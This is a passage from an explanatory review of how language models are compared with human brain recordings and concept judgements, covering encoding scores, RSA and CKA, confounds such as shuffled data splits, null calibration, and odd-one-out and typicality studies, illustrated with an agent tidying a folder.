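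An encoding score also tests prediction in only one direction, from model to brain, so a model could in principle have thousands of activations with no counterpart in the brain and still get a perfect score. RSA and CKA are symmetric, so these extra activations usually lower the score, but harmless differences can lower it too. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that both measures are sensitive to duplicated activations and unequal scaling, although it also explains why the two usually rise and fall together. In the example, adding a second copy of the balanced model's tense activation would lower the model's CKA from 0.95 to 0.82 without adding any information.

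Linear CKA ignores rotation, which spreads the same information over different activations while preserving all the distances between items. An older method, canonical correlation analysis, ignores any reversible linear change, so it would give both the balanced and the tense-heavy model a perfect score. Ignoring so much is a weakness. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), several common measures failed to match corresponding layers in copies of a network trained from different random starting points, while CKA succeeded. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that ordinary CKA gives scores that are too high when there are few items.

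The difference between these measures matters when instructions are incomplete. A high encoding score indicates that the model contains the information found in the brain, but the model may weight it very differently. Sucholutsky and Griffiths's argument about communication depends on whether teacher and student agree about which things are more similar. RSA measures that agreement more directly than an encoding score does.

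### Choices that change the score

The choice of brain region can matter more than the choice of model. Schrimpf and colleagues selected the regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words, and the models they tested scored higher there than in the rest of the brain. An average over the whole cortex includes many areas that have little to do with the task.

Recording methods also differ in coverage and speed. fMRI covers the whole brain but is slow. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the brain's surface and follows activity within fractions of a second, but only in patients who already have electrodes for medical reasons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is also fast and detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) used both fMRI and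 MEG recordings of 102 people reading 400 sentences to find where and when models match the brain. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, an electrode study, found that the sequence of layers in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 corresponds to the sequence of activity in Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe. An fMRI image every two seconds would blur most of that sequence. Slow and fast recordings still share information, as *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that training on fMRI helps to predict ECoG.

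Most studies report only the score of a model's best-matching layer. López-Cardona and colleagues found that this layer is usually in the middle of the model, though its position varies. In Antonello and colleagues' study, scores peaked about three-quarters of the way through the OPT models and much earlier in the LLaMA models. The last layer, from which a model produces its next word or action, is rarely the best match. A high brain score can therefore reflect processing that happens well before the agent chooses which file to move.

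A model's score also depends on the dataset. Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 models on three datasets. The models' scores on two experiments from the same fMRI dataset correlated at 0.94, but the correlations between that dataset and the other two were 0.63 and 0.50. A model that looks especially brain-like in one study may therefore not look so in another.

### The founding studies

Schrimpf and colleagues compared many language models with many brain recordings and looked for what the best-scoring models had in common, as earlier researchers had done for vision. The best model overall was GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. It came close to 100% of the ceiling on one fMRI dataset and one ECoG dataset, both of people reading sentences. On recordings of people listening to five-minute stories, it reached 32% of a ceiling of 0.20, or a raw correlation of about 0.06. The well-known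 "nearly 100%" result therefore applies to isolated sentences and short passages, while understanding a request that depends on a month's work on a project is more like following a story.

Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (r = 0.44). Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores, although those tasks seem more similar to interpreting an instruction. Even untrained versions of the models scored well above chance.

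*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) measured the match word by word. Nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast while 1,339 electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each electrode and each delay before or after a word began. They compared GPT-2's activations, which change with the preceding words, with an older, fixed word list, which gives "shot" the same numbers whether it means a photograph or a drink. GPT-2 significantly predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 that the fixed list did not significantly predict. GPT-2's advantage disappeared when the researchers averaged its activations over every occurrence of a word to remove the local context.

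This is some of the best evidence that brain scores capture meaning in context. Goldstein and colleagues also found information about a word in the recordings up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker said it, and concluded that brains, like language models, constantly predict the next word. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth dispute that kind of inference. They propose that next-word training may simply lead models to discover features useful for many language tasks, including those the brain performs. If so, a match does not imply that the model and the brain work the same way.

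By 2023, using larger models and more recordings, Antonello and colleagues could predict activity in one participant's best voxels at r = 0.82. Predictions were near the ceiling in the precuneus and the higher auditory areas, and well below it in the angular gyrus, which researchers associate with the meaning of language.

### Regions that respond to concepts

In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked beyond the brain's language areas for places that respond to a concept however it is presented. They used fMRI recordings of 17 people who saw 180 concepts, such as "bird" and "seafood", in three forms: in a sentence, in a cloud of related words and with a picture. For each voxel, they correlated the responses to the 180 concepts between each pair of forms and averaged the three correlations. A voxel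 scores highly on this measure, called "semantic consistency", if, for example, it responds strongly to "bird" in all three forms and weakly to "art" in all three.

Across 360 areas of the cortex, the 15 tested models predicted activity better where consistency was higher. The correlation was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. It was only 0.17 for pictures, because the models also predicted visual areas that encode images without necessarily encoding concepts. In one consistent region on the underside of the brain, prediction accuracy rose with consistency but was unrelated to how strongly a voxel responded to language.

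This makes it more plausible that language models share some of people's concepts as well as their grammar. But every stimulus, including the pictures, displayed the concept word, so part of the consistency could come from reading the same word three times. The concepts were also single words, which are far simpler than the thought that a client should not see a pricing note.

The choice of measure can also hide differences between models. The encoding scores barely separated the models, which Ryskina and colleagues attribute to their flexible procedure, which picked the best layer for each model and region and tuned the penalty α for each fit. They then used RSA to compare all 16,110 pairs of concepts. Every model beat a shuffled baseline, but larger models did no better than smaller ones, contrary to the trend in encoding studies. Instruction tuning had no noticeable effect.

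### Brain scores during a video game

In *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used fMRI recordings of 32 people playing Atari-style games. Playing a game is closer to what an agent does than listening to a story, because it requires decisions. The researchers showed the same game frames to vision-language models, which process images and text, and to action models, which have further training in operating software. Some runs included a prompt that asked the model to choose a move or to reason about the scene. For comparison, the researchers also tested two game-playing programs: EMPA, which forms theories about a game's rules, and DDQN, which learns from rewards. The scores below are raw correlations averaged over the whole cortex.

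| Source of the predictions | Raw score |
|---|---|
| Vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL), with prompt | 0.047 |
| Action model (UI-TARS), with prompt | 0.045 |
| Vision-language model, no prompt | 0.029 |
| Action model, no prompt | 0.027 |
| EMPA | 0.013 |
| DDQN | 0.005 |

These numbers are much lower than Antonello and colleagues' 0.82, but that figure is for one person's best voxel, while these are averages that include voxels the models could not predict at all. Counting only voxels with a correlation above 0.05 raises the unprompted vision-language model's score from 0.029 to 0.131.

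Prompting the model to act or reason raised its brain score by more than half, while scrambled text and requests to describe colours generally helped less or not at all. The score therefore depends partly on what the model is doing at the time, so a score measured on stories may not hold when the same model is tidying a folder.

Models can also reach similar scores in different ways. Oota and colleagues calculated how much of the explained variance depended on one prompt alone. For the vision-language model, the action prompt contributed 12.4% and the reasoning prompt 9.5%. For the action model, the action prompt contributed 25.6% and the reasoning prompt −8.2%, which means that adding the reasoning activations made predictions slightly worse.

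In a preliminary test, the researchers gave the same games to Qwen3.5, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Activations at the end of the reasoning scored 0.012, and activations at the end of the final answer scored 0.031. Averaging the activations over all of the reasoning raised its score to 0.036, so the gap depends at least partly on where the researchers read the activations. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the model reasons in an unhuman way and then arrives at a human-like answer. They report that the final answer still tends to match better when they average both parts, but they tested only one model of this kind.

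The researchers also tried to predict each player's most frequent move in a level from the activations. Predictions from the vision-language model's activations were 34% accurate when each type of move counted equally, compared with 17% for chance. But without that weighting, they were 50.3% accurate, compared with 47.5% for always guessing the most common move.

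## Checking that the match is not an artefact

Brain scores need simple baselines, comparable to guessing a player's most common move in the video-game study. If a sentence's position in a passage predicts brain activity almost as well as a language model does, the score is weak evidence that the model shares concepts with the reader.

### Overlap between training and test data

The recordings used to test an encoding model should be independent of those used to fit it, but brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Suppose a participant reads a passage of four sentences. If the researchers shuffle all the sentences in the experiment before splitting them into training and test sets, the third sentence may be in the test set while its neighbours are in the training set. An encoding model can then score well just by predicting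 activity similar to the neighbours'. A contiguous split, which holds out whole passages, prevents this.

Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits in the study that reported nearly 100% of the noise ceiling. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed its three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). They gave each sentence a list of numbers that carries no information about its words but resembles the lists for nearby sentences in the same passage. Lists for different passages are unrelated. With shuffled splits, these lists predicted the fMRI recordings of passage reading better than GPT2-XL did, and they accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the dataset's two experiments. Shuffling also reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, favouring the early and late layers over the middle ones, which did best with contiguous splits.

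Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the analysis to more than 40 models. With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed above zero. Among models that take context into account, better next-word prediction no longer correlated with higher brain scores, which undercuts the original study's most influential result. A model's score on one dataset also poorly predicted its score on another.

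### Sentence position and word rate

Holding out whole passages does not remove patterns that all passages share. Brain activity may change over the course of a passage, whatever the passage is about, and it may differ between long and short sentences. GPT2-XL's activations contain information about sentence position and length even before training. The model adds numbers to each word to mark its place in the text, and when researchers sum the activations over a sentence, longer sentences get larger totals.

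To find out how much of a model's success such features explain, Hadidi and colleagues fitted the features and the model separately and together. With R² as the share of variance explained in the test recordings, the overlap is

overlap = 1 − (R² of both − R² of simple features) ÷ R² of the model.

If the model alone explains 4% of the variance, the simple features 3% and the two together 4.5%, the model adds 1.5 points. That is 37.5% of its own 4%, so the overlap is 62.5%. These are the results for GPT2-XL with contiguous splits:

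| Recordings | Simple features | Overlap with GPT2-XL | Where GPT2-XL added significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages (fMRI) | Position, word rate, fixed word meanings | Over 85% | 3.4% of voxels |
| Single sentences (ECoG) | Position | Over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
| Stories (fMRI) | Position, word rate | Nearly 100% | None of 60 regions |

Position and word rate alone accounted for more than 98% of the score of the untrained version of GPT2-XL on every dataset. There is now little support for Schrimpf and colleagues' argument that the high scores of untrained models are a sign that the architecture itself might be brain-like.

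An overlap of 85% does not mean that 85% of the score is meaningless. In the single-sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes rises word by word as the reader builds up the meaning, so word position may predict that activity because it tracks comprehension. Hadidi and colleagues could not separate the two. The overlap is also unstable when a model explains almost none of the brain activity, as with the stories. These datasets are too small and too regular to show what, or how much, GPT2-XL has in common with a reader.

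### Test items that make different systems look alike

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids some of these problems, but two systems can represent items with similar distances between them while responding to different properties. Suppose someone tests a folder agent on long contracts and short notes. A person who groups documents by legal force and a model that groups them by length will both separate the contracts from the notes, so the RSA score will be high. Adding a one-page contract would expose the difference, because the person would group it with the other contracts and the model would group it with the notes.

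Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this the "mimic effect". They demonstrated it with two artificial systems. The first compares objects by the distance between them, and the second by the angle between them:

κ₁(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² ÷ 2σ²)

κ₂(x, y) = x·y ÷ (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The similarity score between two systems can depend on which objects are used to compare them. If birds lie near the point (1, 4) and bicycles near (4, 1), the two groups are far apart and in different directions, so both systems separate them. If dogs lie near (1, 1) and airplanes near (4, 4), the groups are just as far apart but in the same direction, so the first system separates them and the second treats them as the same. In the simulations, the score was high for birds and bicycles and low for dogs and airplanes,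 although neither system had changed.

Dujmović and colleagues found the same problems with real recordings from monkeys and people. They also argue that the usual image collections make such coincidences likely, because their categories nest inside one another. Statistical correction helps only with confounds that researchers have thought of. A related abstract, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, recommends altering the images to remove such coincidences. Neither work shows that a particular published score is wrong, but together they make a high RSA score on a convenient set of items hard to interpret.

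### Fitting that picks the wrong model

Letting an encoding model reweight activations raises every AI model's score and can hide the differences between AI models. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) measured how often this leads researchers to the wrong model, using a case where the correct model was known.

They started with 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. For each model, they fitted weights that transform its activations so that the similarities S between pictures predict the judgements:

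P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc ÷ T) ÷ [exp(S_ab ÷ T) + exp(S_ac ÷ T) + exp(S_bc ÷ T)].

Picture a is likely to be the odd one out if pictures b and c are very similar. T controls how random the answers are, and Avitan and Golan set it so that the answers varied as much as people's do. They then used one fitted model to generate artificial answers, fitted all 20 models to those answers from scratch, and checked whether the model that produced the answers predicted them best.

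With 100,000 artificial answers, the model that had generated them came first less than half the time. With 4.2 million, it still came first in fewer than 80% of simulations. Picking at random would succeed 5% of the time. The mistakes were systematic, with one version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, repeatedly coming first on data that other models had generated. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights did not help. The fitting had pulled all the models towards human judgements, and the models it had changed most were the hardest to recognise afterwards. Less flexible fitting made the models easier to tell apart, but they then predicted human judgements much less accurately.

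This experiment used judgements about pictures, and Avitan and Golan caution that the problem could be milder or worse with brain recordings. The problem is still a good reason not to read much into a small difference between two brain scores. Real studies are also harder in one respect, because none of the candidate models generated the data.

### Relations between brain regions

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty telling models apart using fMRI. They compared 47 image and video models with recordings of ten people watching three-second clips. For most visual regions, several very different models were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. When the researchers fitted weights, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, so the comparison could not rank them.

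They therefore added a second requirement. A region in one person's brain resembles the same region in another person's brain, and it resembles the other regions to varying degrees. A model layer that matches the region should reproduce this profile of similarities. Suppose the visual region V4 in one person has similarity scores of 0.6 with V4, 0.4 with V3 and 0.2 with V1 in another person. A model layer that scores 0.6 with V4, 0.2 with V3 and 0.4 with V1 matches V4 equally well, but the correlation between the two profiles is only 0.50.

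These profiles were very stable from person to person in the actual recordings, and even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models with equivalent ordinary scores also performed differently on this test. Höfling and colleagues conclude that an ordinary score may be enough for choosing a model to predict brain activity, but that a claim that the model and the brain compute in similar ways needs stronger evidence. They tested only vision models, and the same test would be useful for language models and the brain's language regions.

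### The same words in a different arrangement

"Send the client our notes" and "Send us the client's notes" have nearly the same words but mean very different things. Most sets of sentences contain few such pairs, so a model can get a good similarity score just by tracking which words occur.

One fMRI experiment removed this shortcut. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a 7-tesla scanner. The sentences fell into six groups, each with a shared vocabulary. Within a group, some sentences added or dropped a phrase, while others swapped the roles of the people and things in them. The researchers compared four ways of representing a sentence: an average of fixed word meanings, the activations of transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), a graph of who does what to whom, and a hybrid that stores a separate meaning for each role.

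Over all 5,778 pairs of sentences, RSA scores in the language regions were positive for all four methods, and transformers did no better than the average of word meanings. Over the 918 pairs from within the same group, the average of word meanings scored −0.20, transformers −0.05, the graph 0.05 and the hybrid 0.07. Transformers therefore did much better than the average, which ignores word order, but worse than the graph and the hybrid, which represent roles explicitly. A negative score means that sentences with more similar representations tend to produce less similar brain activity.

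A language model could still send the notes to the right person, because RSA measures how much weight a distinction carries in the overall pattern, and a model can use a distinction that carries little weight. The scores were also low for every method. But the result suggests that a good RSA score on ordinary sentences may mostly reflect shared vocabulary, which is of little use when an instruction leaves something out.

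### Chance scores for wide and deep models

Another problem is that even unrelated systems score above zero on measures of similarity between representations, by an amount that depends on the measure.

A simple measure is neighbour overlap, the fraction of an item's k nearest neighbours in one system that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other. If the systems are unrelated, each neighbour in the first list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being in the second, where n is the number of items, so the expected overlap is also k/(n − 1). With 10 neighbours among 1,000 items, that is 10/999, or about 0.01, however many activations the models have.

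Centred kernel alignment (CKA) behaves differently. Take two unrelated models with d activations each, and n items. The correlation between an activation in one model and an activation in the other is zero on average, but in a finite sample it is rarely exactly zero, and its square averages about 1/n. CKA's numerator adds up d² of these squares, which makes d²/n. If the activations within each model are also unrelated to one another, the denominator comes to about d + d²/n, so

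chance CKA ≈ d ÷ (n + d).

With 1,000 items, two unrelated models with 100 activations each would score about 0.09, and two with 1,000 would score 0.50. Activations in real models are correlated, so these exact figures don't apply to them, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that the chance score rises with the number of activations for CKA, RSA and several other common measures.

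Depth adds to the problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each provide 900 comparisons. If chance scores were independent and varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 900 would be about 0.03. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so they can look more similar to other systems for no other reason than their size. (Size can confound comparisons of behaviour too.)

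The same paper proposes a correction called null calibration:

1. Shuffle the items in one system, so that "contract" in the first is paired with, say, "holiday photo" in the second.
2. Recompute the score by exactly the same procedure, including the search for the best layer.
3. Repeat this many times (200 in the paper's main simulations), and take a threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
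4. Rescale the real score s to (s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), and count anything below zero as zero.

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. The method assumes that, if there were no real relationship, any pairing of items would be as likely as any other. Sentences from the same passage violate that assumption, so researchers using brain recordings would have to shuffle whole passages or otherwise preserve the order within them.

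### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, retested

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. Their main evidence was that stronger language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, measured on 1,024 pictures and their captions. If the hypothesis is right, and if human brains are converging on the same model of reality, neural networks should become more brain-like without anyone aiming for it.

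*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applied null calibration to 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the paper found no systematic rise in the calibrated scores with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models are converging on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them.

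Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement is very detailed. Among only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be other vehicles because there is nothing closer. Among millions, the nearest neighbours can be cars in the same pose for the vision model and captions about the same make for the language model. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap for ten neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62, so the size of the collection alone does not explain the drop. Overlap between text and images was stable only when the neighbour lists grew with the collection, to 1% of all items.

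They also checked whether newer language models continued the trend of stronger models matching vision models more closely. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models were stronger than the original ones but did not match vision models more closely. The trend partly continued on tests closer to next-word prediction.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agreement is confined to close neighbours. It connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counted how many links two models shared. After calibration, this overlap also tended to rise with model ability, so the agreement extends to the overall layout. When the linked items also had to be about the same distance apart in both models, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

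The retests are still consistent with a narrower hypothesis, that text and image models increasingly agree about which things belong together at a fairly coarse level. In the folder, that agreement might be enough to separate contracts from holiday photos, but it breaks down for items as similar as two drafts from March. None of the three retests compared models with brains, so they apply to brain similarity only by analogy.

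### What more careful studies find

Shuffled splits are uncommon outside the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of other recordings and found shuffled splits in only one. An earlier version of their paper had a more sweeping title, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, but in the published version they state that the results do not imply a failure of the whole field.

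A neuroscientist's review of the earlier version, published on the page *Open reviews* (2025), lists studies that avoided the error, some of which the reviewer worked on. Caucheteux and King used contiguous splits, as did Goldstein and colleagues. Antonello and colleagues tested on separate stories. The reviewer also points out that Caucheteux and King found a link between next-word prediction and brain scores in about 100 people with fMRI and 95 with MEG, compared with five to ten people in each of the three disputed datasets. Many fMRI studies since 2016 have controlled for word rate. Fewer have controlled for position, although Antonello and colleagues did so by dropping the first 100 seconds of each story from their test data.

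Several newer studies report matches that pass other checks. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) found that the match with fMRI persists after compressing the activations to fewer dimensions and with new similarity measures, and that it is specific to models trained on human language. The match also depends on the models having information about word position. This could be because word order is essential to meaning, or because position is a confound, as Hadidi and colleagues identified.

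*Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* (2026) used electrical recordings from the scalp to compare a language model's activations with several baselines. Scrambling which word went with which brain response reduced the correlation to 0.001. Using random numbers for each word gave 0.01, and using fixed word meanings gave 0.057. The model's activations did much better than any of these. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found a match in Chinese, English and French, but neither a layer's success at predicting the next word nor how much it compresses information explained why some layers matched better than others.

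*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) also found that model activations predict recordings in three further datasets, and it tests separately whether the model and the brain perform similar computations. Separating these two questions seems right. There is good evidence that language models can predict brain activity beyond what trivial features explain, particularly with long, natural stories and many hours of recordings, but much weaker evidence that one model is more brain-like than another. A user choosing between two agents for the folder would need evidence that compares models.

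### A checklist for brain scores

1. Did the researchers hold out whole passages or stories for the test?
2. How much does the model add to sentence position, word rate and fixed word meanings?
3. How does a copy with random weights score? *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses such copies to measure what training adds, and warns against interpreting a brain score without a matched reference.
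4. Did the researchers choose the layer before they saw the test scores, or correct for the search?
5. Do the test items separate the concept of interest from length, vocabulary and other things that usually go with it?
6. Does the ranking of models hold on a second dataset and with a less flexible measure?
7. In a simulation where one of the models generated the data, does the procedure pick that model?
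8. Does the model also reproduce how the brain region relates to other regions?

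## Testing whether model and people share concepts

Before it acts, an agent told to tidy a folder has to decide which files are clutter, which are drafts and which are urgent. A brain score would not show how a model sorts files this way, even if it passed all of the checks above. Asking people and models which things belong together tests their categories directly, and it works even on commercial models whose activations are secret.

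### The odd-one-out task

A person sees three things and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), which describes a method for analysing the answers, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair. The third item also gives a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that people might pair a tomato with milk when the third item is a table, because both are food. They might not when the third item is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

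Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. They form 1.06 billion possible triples, far too many to ask about. In the largest dataset, 12,340 people made 4.7 million usable choices, or 0.44% of the total. Researchers estimate the rest by building a concept space, in which every object has a weight on each of several dozen dimensions, such as "food-related" or "red". The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights:

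S_xy = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …

The formula that Avitan and Golan used, with T set to 1, converts these similarities into predicted choices. A program starts with random weights and adjusts them to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It allows no negative weights, so one dimension cannot cancel another, and it penalises large weights, so most shrink to zero. People can then usually name a dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

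Suppose two dimensions are enough to describe three files in the folder: whether a file is part of the client deal and whether it is out of date.

| File | Person's weights (deal, out of date) | Agent's weights (deal, out of date) |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Signed contract | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Last year's lunch menu | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

For the person, the draft and the contract have a similarity of 4, the draft and the menu 1, and the contract and the menu 0. The person therefore picks the menu as the odd one out 94% of the time (e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰)). For the agent, the draft and the menu have the similarity of 4, so it picks the contract 94% of the time. Both represent the draft as part of the deal and as old, but they weight those two facts differently, so the agent is more likely than the person to clear the draft away with the menu.

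### Objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) put 4.7 million of these questions to each of two models. They gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the pictures and ChatGPT-3.5 short descriptions of the objects. They then built a 66-dimension space from each model's answers and compared it with one built from people's answers.

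| Source of the choices | Its own new choices that the space predicts | Ceiling | Dimensions that match a human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | n/a |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% | 42 of 66 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 31 of 66 |

The percentages show how well each space summarises the system it came from, where chance is 33.3%. Only the last column measures agreement with people. A model's dimension counts as a match if its correlation with a human dimension exceeds 0.4.

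The spaces also reproduced familiar categories. When a simple program used them to sort objects into 18 groups, such as animals and vehicles, it was right 87.1% of the time with the human space, 83.4% with ChatGPT's and 78.3% with Gemini's. Under representational similarity analysis, ChatGPT's space matched brain recordings of people looking at photographs about 60% as well as the human space did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. This is some of the better evidence that a model that matches people's judgements can also match their brain activity, at least for objects.

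The mismatches were systematic. People had dimensions for red, white and black that neither model had, and they sometimes chose by colour where ChatGPT chose by meaning. The models also split categories more finely, for example by separating vegetables from other food. Both models are now very old. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 2,171 questions and still found notable differences from people.

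A network trained only on images differs from people in the opposite direction. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied the image classifier VGG-16. Because it cannot answer questions, they used its activations to find the two most similar pictures in a triple and treated that pair as its choice. They did this for 20 million triples drawn from 24,102 pictures. The choices yielded 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. Two experts labelled each dimension as visual, semantic (concerned with what the thing is) or mixed. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while the network relied much more on visual and mixed ones. Four other image networks showed the same bias.

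People therefore use appearance more than ChatGPT-3.5 did and less than image classifiers do. Two models could get the same overall score for agreement with people but make errors on different objects, so the dimensions are more informative than the score. Mahner and colleagues also warn that a dimension's name can mislead. Many of the network's dimensions looked like human ones when people viewed the top-scoring pictures, but a direct comparison showed that the other high-scoring pictures differed substantially from those on the human dimensions.

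Other comparisons also find partial agreement. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked models how similar pairs of natural objects were, and found that the main axes of the space built from those answers corresponded closely to people's. *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, a conference abstract, reports that GPT-4o and people made the same odd-one-out choice about materials 47% of the time, which is well above chance but far from full agreement. Developers can also train models on such judgements, as *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) does.

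### Typical and untypical members

Two people can agree that robins and penguins are birds, and also that a robin is the better example. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 40 open models agree with people in both ways, using classic psychology experiments that cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

The researchers first used a program to group the items by their representations, then compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layers. The researchers then measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category's name, such as "robin" or "penguin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with people's ratings of how typical the item was. Most correlations were below 0.2. The layers that separated categories best also matched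 the typicality ratings less well than the models' input layers did.

An agent with this profile would recognise a file called "Contract draft v2" as a draft, but it would be less reliable with an atypical draft, such as a signed copy on which somebody has pencilled new terms.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more than people do. They score a grouping by adding two costs. One is the number of bits needed to specify the groups,

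bits = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c,

where N is the number of items and n_c is the size of each group. Eight files in two groups of four cost 1 bit, and in four groups of two they cost 2. The other cost is the average squared distance of the items from the centre of their group. The models' groupings always had a lower total cost than the human categories. But the program that formed the models' groups works by minimising those same squared distances, so it had an advantage that the human categories did not.

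The low typicality scores may also reflect how the models were tested. Shani and colleagues needed access to representations, so they could not test closed models, and they did not ask any model which bird was more typical. A model's answers can be more human-like than its representations suggest. Du and colleagues compared the two for an open vision-language model, Qwen2-VL. Similarities based on its choices correlated with people's at 0.70, while those computed from its activations correlated at 0.42. For the text model Llama 3.1, the gap was small (0.51 and 0.49). An agent's conduct depends on its choices, so tests of choices are more relevant here.

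One of the best models in Shani and colleagues' study was BERT-large, which is very small by current standards and scored 0.60 on categories and 0.38 on typicality. Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, compared models with the 180-concept brain recordings that Ryskina and colleagues used. Two vision-language models from 2019 matched the recordings better than newer models that can hold a conversation. None of these older models can carry out an instruction like "tidy the folder", so human-like concepts are not enough to make a model follow instructions.

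### Senses, actions and feelings

Agreement also depends on which aspect of a concept the test covers. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. The scales covered general qualities (such as how good or exciting a thing is), the senses, and actions with different parts of the body. For each model and scale, they checked whether the model's ratings matched a person's as closely as another person's did.

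| Kind of scale | Comparisons with no sign that the model was further away | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Actions | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on vision-related scales, which Xu and colleagues link to its training on images. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the images, and the same trend was weaker between Google's two models. Weak concepts of smell or grip would matter much less for a model tidying a folder than for a robot tidying a kitchen, because the relevant qualities in a folder are closer to "good", "important" and "embarrassing".

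Tests of newer models on abstract words are less reassuring. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated three psychology experiments with 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one, the models listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four types: senses and actions, feelings and internal states, social matters, and associations between words. The researchers then correlated the mix of types for each noun with the mix in people's answers.

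The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.37 with people's, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. They resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better. The original participants had answered in German, which might account for some of the gap. But a second listing experiment with other words and participants gave much the same result, 0.33 against 0.91.

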